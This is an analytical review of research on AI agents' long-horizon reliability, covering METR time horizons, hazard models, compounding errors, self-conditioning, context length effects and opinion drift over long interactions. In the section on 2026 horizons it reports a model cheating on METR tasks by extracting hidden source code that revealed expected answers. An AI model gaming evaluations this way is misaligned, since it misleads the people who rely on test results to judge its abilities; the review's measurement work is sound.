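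Increasing the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

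### Horizons in 2026

The 50% horizon of the best public models passed ten hours early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model was near the limit of what the test can measure, because the test has few very long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

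The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, METR calculated a doubling time of 165 days with the old suite and 131 days with the enlarged one.

By June, horizon estimates depended most on how cheating was scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

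*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November, and it used much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report that cites The Information, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks let METR test stronger models than before, but the scale is less exact because the human times for these tasks are mostly estimates.

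Horizons may be far shorter on ordinary office work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. Faisal reports that Naam's horizons for real work, at 80% success, were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam calculated these by converting scores on Epoch AI's combined index into METR horizons, which adds error. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and checked automatically.

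### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves. In statistics, the hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If an agent's hazard is constant for each minute a person would need, its success rate halves with every further stretch of a fixed length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does:

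$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_q}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

Here $T_q$ is the horizon at success rate $q$. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. The number 69 appears again because this is the $p^n$ model with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 12-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

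Ord's curve fitted the results of the six agents in METR's chart about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, and the difference from the predicted 0.32 is within the noise. Ord also noted that if the hazard fell steadily from one model to the next, that would explain why the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. This is weaker support, because any curve that stretches without changing shape would make both horizons grow at the same rate.

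A constant hazard rate fits newer models less well. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. The 80% horizon is therefore about one eighth of the 50% horizon, but it would be about one third if the hazard rate were constant. The uncertainty intervals are wide, but the other models Metavert lists also have 80% horizons four to ten times shorter than their 50% horizons.

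*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews later attempts to fit a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, where $s$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa < 1$. Hamilton's fits gave $\kappa$ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the strongest models and about 0.37 for humans. In 2026, Ord replaced the constant hazard with a falling one.

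For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means that more of the failures come on short tasks. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. The model with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 37 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

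The hazard may be constant on each task and only seem to fall overall because the tasks vary in difficulty, as Ord noted in his original essay. For example, an agent with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the other half would succeed on 56% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, its success rate on four-hour tasks would be the square of that, 31%. It would actually be 41%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier tasks.

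Zhao proves that a curve like METR's can't show whether the hazard rises or falls as an agent works through a task. Even if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs can help because, if each task has a constant hazard, four runs of a one-hour task are as likely to all succeed as one run of a four-hour task is to succeed. The 50% horizon for pass^4 should then be a quarter of the ordinary one. Merlet Echavarría, whose figures Zhao cites, found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter in METR's data, rather than four times. This points to a hazard that rises as the agent works, the opposite of what Ord later concluded.

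But the inference also assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on two open models, using a task in which a program can check every step. In four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in the shorter and longer versions of the task. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause the largest part of the drop. Success falls more slowly across METR's tasks than a single half-life predicts, but nobody yet knows whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works on one of them.

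### "Beyond pass@1" and its four metrics

METR's horizon summarizes an agent's results as a single task length. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) propose four measures that keep more detail. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, split equally into four groups by how long they take a human: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and more than two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

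The "reliability decay curve" is defined as a plot of pass^k against task length, but the published curves show the average success rate of single runs. With the basic scaffold, that rate fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the successively longer groups. The shortest tasks did not reveal some large differences between models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B solved 75% and 76% of the shortest tasks, but 55% and 34% of the longest.

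Measured in human time, success in the study by Khanal and colleagues falls more slowly than a constant hazard implies, which agrees with the METR data. Khanal and colleagues say that it falls faster than the $p^n$ model predicts. They treat the 30-minute-to-two-hour tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones. For Qwen3 30B, one of their examples, the predicted success rate is then $0.758^4$, or 33%, and Qwen scored 22%. But eight of the ten models scored higher than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, scored 85%, compared with a prediction of 74%. The longer tasks also take humans at least six times as long as the shortest ones, and with a factor of six all ten models beat the prediction.

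The type of work made a large difference. The "graceful degradation score" gives partial credit by adding up the weights $w_i$ of the subtasks an agent completes:

$$\text{GDS} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[\text{subtask } i \text{ completed}]$$

From the shortest to the longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. If each call succeeds 98% of the time, all the calls succeed in 89% of six-call tasks but only 67% of twenty-call tasks.

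Partial credit separates agents that nearly finish a task from those that barely start, which is useful when few runs succeed outright. But it can also make a useless result look partly successful. In one task, an agent has to speed up a program's database queries. It gets 0.25 for finding the cause and 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, so it could score 0.60 with a fix that corrupts the data.

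The second scaffold added a notepad whose contents the agent saw at every step. It didn't clearly help any model on the two groups of longer tasks, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score by 0.14. Each run was limited to 120,000 input tokens, and the notes used some of these, so the result may not hold for agents with a higher limit.

### Variance amplification and the ceiling

The "variance amplification factor" (VAF) is the variance of success rates across long tasks divided by the variance across short ones. The published values pool the two longer groups of tasks and the two shorter ones. The four strongest models scored between 2.37 and 2.60, while the weakest scored 0.26. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high VAF indicates capability, and advise buyers to prefer models with both a high VAF and a high success rate on long tasks.

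A simpler explanation is that the strong models are near the ceiling on short tasks. If a share $P$ of runs succeeds, a single pass/fail result has variance $P(1-P)$, which is largest at 50% and almost vanishes near 0% and 100%. The two average success rates therefore predict a ratio on their own:

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Ratio of $P(1-P)$ | Published VAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
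| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

For all ten models, the prediction is within 0.35 of the published value, so the factor adds little information beyond the two success rates. It can also mislead, because a model that solved 94% of both short and long tasks would match MiniMax M2.5 on short tasks and beat it on long ones, but would have a factor of about 1, well below MiniMax M2.5's. Because the variance is calculated across tasks, the factor doesn't isolate variation between runs of the same task. System A would have a higher variance than system B, even though its results never vary from run to run.

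The "meltdown onset point" is meant to catch the moment when an agent stops making sense, for example by repeating the same call or inventing results. It uses the entropy of the last five tool calls,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of calls that went to tool $i$. The detector reports a meltdown when $H$ exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five calls earlier. In five calls, $H$ can exceed that threshold only if the agent used at least four different tools. An agent that reads a file, searches the web, opens a page and saves its notes can set off the alarm, while one that calls the same tool over and over has an entropy of zero and never will.

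This may explain what Khanal and colleagues call the "MOP paradox". On the longest tasks, the detector reported meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these two models had the highest partial-credit scores. It reported none for most of the weaker models. The researchers suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes break down. The results are equally consistent with competent agents simply using a wider range of tools. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require checking what the agents actually did in the flagged runs.

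## Telling compounding errors from decay during a task

Suppose a coding agent usually succeeds when asked to make one repair to a program, but rarely completes a job of four repairs. Four repairs give it more chances to fail, even if all are equally easy. The repairs in larger jobs may also be harder. A third possibility is decay during the task, where the agent's earlier work interferes with later repairs because the program now contains its mistakes or because its context is full of old messages and tool results.

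A falling success curve can't separate compounding errors from decay. Suppose an agent finishes 90% of two-repair jobs and 60% of four-repair jobs. If all the repairs were equally hard and independent, it would finish 81% of the longer jobs. The last two repairs must have gone worse than the first two, but the curve would look the same whether they were harder to begin with or became harder because of the first two. Even a curve that fits the $p^n$ model perfectly doesn't rule out decay, since easier steps late in a task can hide it.

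Current models still produce such curves. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a 3D world. On one set of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step simulations as on short ones. The number of steps an agent actually takes is an even worse guide, because failures add steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

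Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, match each cause with a comparison that can isolate it:

| Cause | What changes in longer tasks | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding errors | More steps have to succeed | Measure each step separately and multiply the success rates |
| Harder steps | The steps themselves are more difficult | Use short and long tasks whose steps are equally hard on their own |
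| Effects of earlier work | Text, files or mistakes accumulate | Repeat the same step with the history kept, reset or repaired |

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which every step is equally easy. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, adds its number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The prompt supplies the numbers and the user supplies the words in order, so the model needs no outside knowledge or plan.

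The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. In separate tests, the models made almost no errors when looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in keeping track of the total while doing both.

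To test whether compounding alone explained this, Sinha and colleagues also measured turn accuracy, the share of turns in which the model correctly updates its own previous total. If the model wrongly replied 58 after "coach" and the next word is worth 10, 68 counts as a correct update. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on. Compounding alone would have left it flat, because this measure doesn't count an old mistake again.

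Accuracy could fall during a long task because the conversation grows longer or because it contains mistakes. Researchers separated the two causes by replacing the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and controlling what share were wrong. They then compared accuracy at turn 100, so that only the errors in the history differed. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context has an effect. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest this happens because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a series of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

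Increasing model size helped with decay during a task but not with compounding errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models still lasted for more turns overall, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

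Asking models to recheck their total at every turn had mixed results. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but that method suits this task unusually well because a running sum depends only on the last total and the next word.

The experiment shows that self-conditioning exists but doesn't measure how often it causes failures in real work. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and found a similar pattern in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). These estimates are rough because the researchers had to judge from written descriptions whether an earlier mistake had led to later ones.

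### Does reasoning before answering help?

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the errors did no harm. Reinforcement learning may also explain the result, because it rewards correct results instead of likely text. Gemma3 models that the researchers only prompted to think step by step still showed self-conditioning.

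Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than about six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These counts date from 2025, and newer models have replaced all four. Step counts have probably risen since then, as METR's time horizons have, but the two measure different things and can't be converted into each other. The researchers warn that a model could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel, which would raise its count without making it better at long sequences of steps. So they repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and again found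 that reasoning greatly increased the length models could manage.

Later work suggests that reasoning doesn't always protect a model from earlier mistakes. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems with one or two wrong attempts at solving each, and told them to check the attempts before writing their own solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of difficult science questions, one wrong attempt cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 58% to 34%.

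The effect was much smaller in the strongest models, which the researchers tested only on competition mathematics. GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on one set of problems and hardly changed on another. Telling models that the attempt was wrong usually didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new solutions still resembled the wrong ones.

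The two studies used models from the same Qwen3 family, so the tasks probably explain the difference. A wrong total in the running-sum test is a bare number that the model can ignore. Cheng and colleagues showed models a whole line of argument about the problem and asked them to examine it. An agent that rereads its failed attempt at fixing a bug is in a similar position.

### Longer contexts

A long context can cause errors even when nothing in it is wrong. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested models on long lists of small jobs: doing sums, sorting identifiers, looking up variables and rearranging tables. The combined length of input and output ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over seven open models, accuracy was 62.8% lower in relative terms at the longest length than at the shortest. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of them, fell from 90.9% to 55.4%,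 and Nemotron 3 Super fell from 71.1% to 13.8%.

Ordinary compounding can't explain this drop, because the researchers scored each record separately and averaged the results. But the number of records grew with the context, so a model that lost its place had more records left to get wrong. In one version of the test, the records were unnumbered and the grader matched them by position, so skipping one record made all the later ones wrong. At 128,000 tokens, removing the numbers cut accuracy by about two thirds on sorting and lookups. In the sorting task, models often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, which suggests that they could still sort but had lost their place.

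The errors were also very unevenly spread. At 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek got 96% of the arithmetic right but only 26% of the table work. It completed 17% of documents without a mistake, which would be almost impossible if each of the hundreds of records had an independent 45% chance of being wrong. All these results are for models with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Willette and colleagues left out closed models because, in pilot runs, those models often declined the task, stopped early or asked for clarification.

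A model can also lose access to earlier information while its writing stays fluent. In *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a test called ThreeH that measures three distances. The stability horizon is how long a model can run before it gets worse at predicting the next token. The access horizon is how far back a change in the text can still affect the output. The utility horizon is how far back necessary information can lie while the model still does a task well enough:

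$$H_{\text{stab}} = \sup\{T : \Delta L(t) \le \epsilon \text{ for all } t \le T\}, \qquad H_{\text{util}} = \sup\{d : S(d) \ge \alpha\}$$

Here $\Delta L(t)$ is the increase in prediction error at position $t$, $S(d)$ is the task score when the information is $d$ tokens back, and $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ are limits that the tester chooses.

In one test, a model could keep only 2,048 tokens in memory while it read a stream of 128,000. When it kept just the latest tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose to 5.4 times its starting value. Perplexity rose by only 4% when the model also kept the first four tokens of the stream, a known remedy that steadies its internal calculations. But when the model was asked about a fact from about 16,000 tokens earlier and given four possible answers, it was right 25% of the time, no better than guessing. The four saved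 tokens couldn't help because the model had processed them before the fact appeared. Adding a searchable store of old text raised recall to 78%.

Fluent messages late in a task are therefore weak evidence that an agent still has access to its original instructions. To check, testers have to ask the agent about those instructions or give it a task that depends on them.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a single number for how far an agent falls short of what its performance on separate stages would predict. Testers divide a long task into stages with clear pass conditions. They then start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already done correctly, and measure its success rate $q_i$. The agent has to have the same model, tools and scaffold as in the full run. The horizon residual compares the product of these rates with the success rate in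 complete runs:

$$P_{\text{expected}} = \prod_i q_i, \qquad \Gamma_H = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

In their example, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time. If errors only compound, it should complete all four in $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of runs. If it does so in only 10%, the residual is $\ln(0.41/0.10) \approx 1.41$, which means it succeeds about a quarter as often as expected. A residual near zero means compounding is enough to explain the result. A negative residual means the agent does better in full runs than expected, perhaps because it recovers from mistakes or learns about the program as it works.

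The residual can also be split up by stage. If $r_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$ in full runs, among runs that have passed every earlier stage, then

$$\Gamma_H = \sum_i \ln\frac{q_i}{r_i}$$

Suppose the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third has the largest shortfall, and its contribution of 0.6 means that success drops from 80% to 44%. That repair is a good place to start looking, but the shortfall doesn't show the cause, because the agent may have damaged the program during the first repair without anything failing until the third. To find the cause, testers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by clearing the conversation while leaving the program as it is.

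Estimating the residual takes many runs. With 100 independent trials of each repair and 100 of the whole job, the approximate 95% interval around 1.41 would be 0.8 to 2.0, but with 20 of each it would widen to about 0 to 2.8. The stage-by-stage figures are even less certain, because only about 14 of 100 full runs would reach the fourth repair.

The result also depends on how testers divide the task and what they give the agent at each starting point. If they describe a stage as "update the API", the agent no longer has to work out where to look. Simple multiplication doesn't work for tasks that allow several routes or second attempts, which need a simulation instead. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them. None of the studies they reviewed carries out the whole procedure, but two make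 the central comparison between a clean start and inherited work.

### Inheriting one's own code

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) groups 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The bugs in each chain involve overlapping code. In one condition, the agent started each bug from code in which the project's developers had correctly fixed the earlier bugs. In the other, it started from code containing its own earlier edits, with a fresh conversation for each bug. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing the context, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when starting from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when starting from their own edits.

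GPT-5.5's results by position show where the difference arises:

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| The agent's own edits | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

By elimination, the decline comes from the state of the code. Harder steps can't explain it, because the later bugs were easier when the agent started from correct code. Compounding can't explain it either, because the table gives the success rate for each bug separately. Nor can a long conversation, since the agent started a new one for each bug. In a third condition, the agent kept its conversation from one bug to the next. This made little difference to the average success rate (36.9%), though GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%.

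Agents failed to fix 663 later bugs when working from their own edits, but fixed 318 of them when they started from correct code. Jin and colleagues attribute all 318 failures to the agent's earlier work. Some are probably due to run-to-run variation, because an agent that fixes a bug half the time will often pass in one condition and fail in the other.

When the researchers could trace such a failure to a particular file, the agent had changed too little about nine times as often as it had changed too much. A fault in the benchmark may explain part of this imbalance. The original developers sometimes reorganised code beyond what the bug report asked for, and tests for later bugs rely on those changes, so an agent that did exactly what the report said would fail those tests. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it affects only a small portion of chains.

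The share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. Most of the harm came after an earlier bug had gone unfixed, when the chain had already failed. The horizon residual would also miss much of the damage that one failed repair does to the next repair, because it is calculated at each stage only from runs that passed all the earlier ones.

*ChainSWE* also shows how much the residual depends on the prediction. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three success rates from correct code predicts that the agent will fix every bug in 33% of chains. When it started each bug from correct code, it fixed every bug in only about 24% of chains. When it worked from its own edits, it did so in 23%. The residual is therefore about 0.37 if the prediction is 33%, and 0.04 if it is 24%. Peng and colleagues recommend making the prediction within each task before averaging, which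 supports the smaller residual.

### Building features in sequence

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences. It reconstructed 98 development steps, or milestones, from the histories of seven open-source projects, with 9 to 23 per project. Models scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the project's real code. When they had to build on their own work throughout, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%. On scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

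These scores aren't success rates. Each is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of a milestone's new tests that the agent gets to pass, and precision, which falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}+1}{N_{\text{fixed}}+N_{\text{broken}}+1}$$

A milestone averages 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 50 old ones has a precision of 26% and a score of 42%, even though more than 99% of the old tests still pass. The score is therefore very sensitive to side effects. The best agent completed 13.4% of milestones by the stricter standard of passing every new and old test.

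Separating the two parts of the score shows more clearly what goes wrong. As the projects went on, agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate, but their cumulative precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write code but failed to keep existing features working, and that the unrepaired faults then interfered with later milestones. Agents also took more turns on later milestones than on the same milestones started from clean code.

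The fall from over 80% to 38% is good evidence that success on separate milestones overstates how well an agent can maintain a program. It is not a horizon residual, as Peng and colleagues note, because nobody has combined the separate scores into a prediction for the whole sequence. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current ones may do better.

### Cleaning up the history

Shortening or correcting the history, to remove old text and mistakes that may cause errors, has had mixed results. Trimming helped in the running-sum test, where only the last total matters. But in *ChainSWE*, working from their own edits reduced agents' accuracy by 33% when they kept their full transcripts and by 40% when they summarised them.

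*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also found that success fell faster as the number of steps grew when the agent saw a shortened history. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. The models were mostly small or old and the tasks were artificial, so the effects may differ in size for current agents. But a summary that drops a needed detail would harm any model in the same way.

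A corrected history can also mislead a model if the work still contains the mistake. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents partway through a planning task after they had entered a wrong value in a grid. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. When the researchers added a truthful note about the mistake and the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful information. When they instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid, accuracy was 44%, compared with 50% when the history was unchanged.

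The two edits differ in more than truthfulness, since the note came from the user and the rewritten entry seemed to be the agent's own. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the facts instead, by either keeping or undoing a change that an agent had made to a database. They showed the next model a message saying that the change had succeeded or failed. A success message raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 49% when the change had been kept, and lowered it from 45% to 28% when it had been undone.

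In the running-sum test, earlier mistakes exist only in the history, so correcting it removes them completely. But correcting an agent's history can leave mistakes in its files and databases. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests long data-analysis jobs, found that resetting the agent's code environment partway through helped on tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt on tasks where it had been doing well.

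## How long interactions change what a model says and does

A long interaction can change a model's opinions, its success rate, the goal it works towards and the rules it follows. Testers measure these changes by asking the same question, or checking whether the model follows the same instruction, at the start and again at later turns. They should ideally ask each question in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. Otherwise the question and its answer stay in the history and can affect later measurements.

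The comparison also needs a control. Suppose a model supports a proposal in 20% of fresh conversations, and in 35% of conversations in which it has read a long political book. Some of the rise might come from reading anything that long. Let $s_0$ be the share of support in fresh conversations, $s_c$ the share after the political book, and $s_n$ the share after a neutral text of the same length. Then

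$$s_c - s_0 = (s_n - s_0) + (s_c - s_n)$$

If support is 24% after the model reads a cookery book, 4 points of the 15-point change come from long text in general and 11 from the political content. Each percentage has to come from repeated runs, because answers also vary by chance.

### Opinions after reading and debate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views before and after a long task. In the debate task, two models from different developers argued opposite sides of 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions, which were requests that one model would answer and the other would refuse. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. In the research task, the models themselves searched for material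 on the same figures.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a stance, and another model judged which stance the chosen action reflected. The table gives the percentage of stated opinions that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
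| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

A model's stated opinions are a poor substitute for observing its actions. After research, GPT-5 changed under 2% of its stated opinions but about 10% of its actions. When one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another, the other's stated opinions shifted in the early rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Persuasion also shifted GPT-5 more than debate did, and GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its opinions when the other model tried to persuade it by supplying relevant facts.

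The smaller figures in the table could be mostly noise. A model that picks the same side 93% of the time on every question will give different answers to about 13% of them when asked twice, which is close to GPT-5's figure of 13.5% for reading. The main results include no comparison with neutral text of the same length. Geng and colleagues report a chi-square test for reading and research, but it shows that the models shift at different rates, not that they shift more than expected by chance.

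The direction of the changes is better evidence of drift than the share of answers that changed, because random flips would mostly cancel out. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the survey questions. That share rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. So the drift is real, but for GPT-5 it is much smaller than the share of answers that changed.

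### Drift or a proper update?

In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of the study, Geng asks which beliefs should stay fixed over a long interaction and which should change. For factual questions, Bayes' rule gives an answer:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{false})}$$

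Suppose a model gives a medicine a 50% chance of working, then reads a trial report that would be four times as likely to appear if the medicine works than if it doesn't. The model should now put the chance at 80%, and one that stayed at 50% would be stable but wrong. Reading the same report again shouldn't change the estimate, and neither should reading a report about a different medicine. If the model reads two reports, their order shouldn't affect its final estimate. Testers can check all of this without knowing whether the medicine works.

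Nobody can calculate such ratios for opinions on gun control, but testers can check whether the text was relevant to the question. Geng and colleagues hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. On ten questions and three conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83% to 90% of cases. They conclude that the general framing of the texts, rather than specific information, changed the model's answers. If so, the change is hard to defend as an update on evidence. But a text of 80,000 words has around 4,000 sentences, so hiding 200 leaves about 95% of it, including any argument that is indirectly relevant to gun control.

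In the debates on safety questions, Claude often refused the requests, and the researchers say this made it more likely to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Some of GPT-5's large shift may therefore be a move from answering harmful requests to refusing them, which most people would call an improvement. The percentage of changed answers doesn't show whether they moved in that direction or the other.

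Goals and rules need another standard, which is whether someone with the authority to change them has done so. An agent should drop a goal when its operator replaces it, and keep it when a stranger complains. A fair test therefore includes cases where the model ought to change, since otherwise a model that ignores everything it reads would get a perfect score. (A user who only repeats that an answer is wrong supplies almost no evidence. Tests of deliberate pushback study that case.)

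### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do as well when a user explains a task bit by bit as when the user explains it all at once. They used 600 tasks, including Python functions, database queries and school mathematics. One task asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user.

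The researchers ran each of 15 models ten times on each task in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations. When the information came in pieces over the conversation, average performance was 39% lower, in relative terms, than with the original instruction. As a control, they put all the pieces into a single message as a list. The models kept 95% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1's score on database queries was 93.0 with the original instruction, 86.5 with the list and 46.0 in the split conversation.

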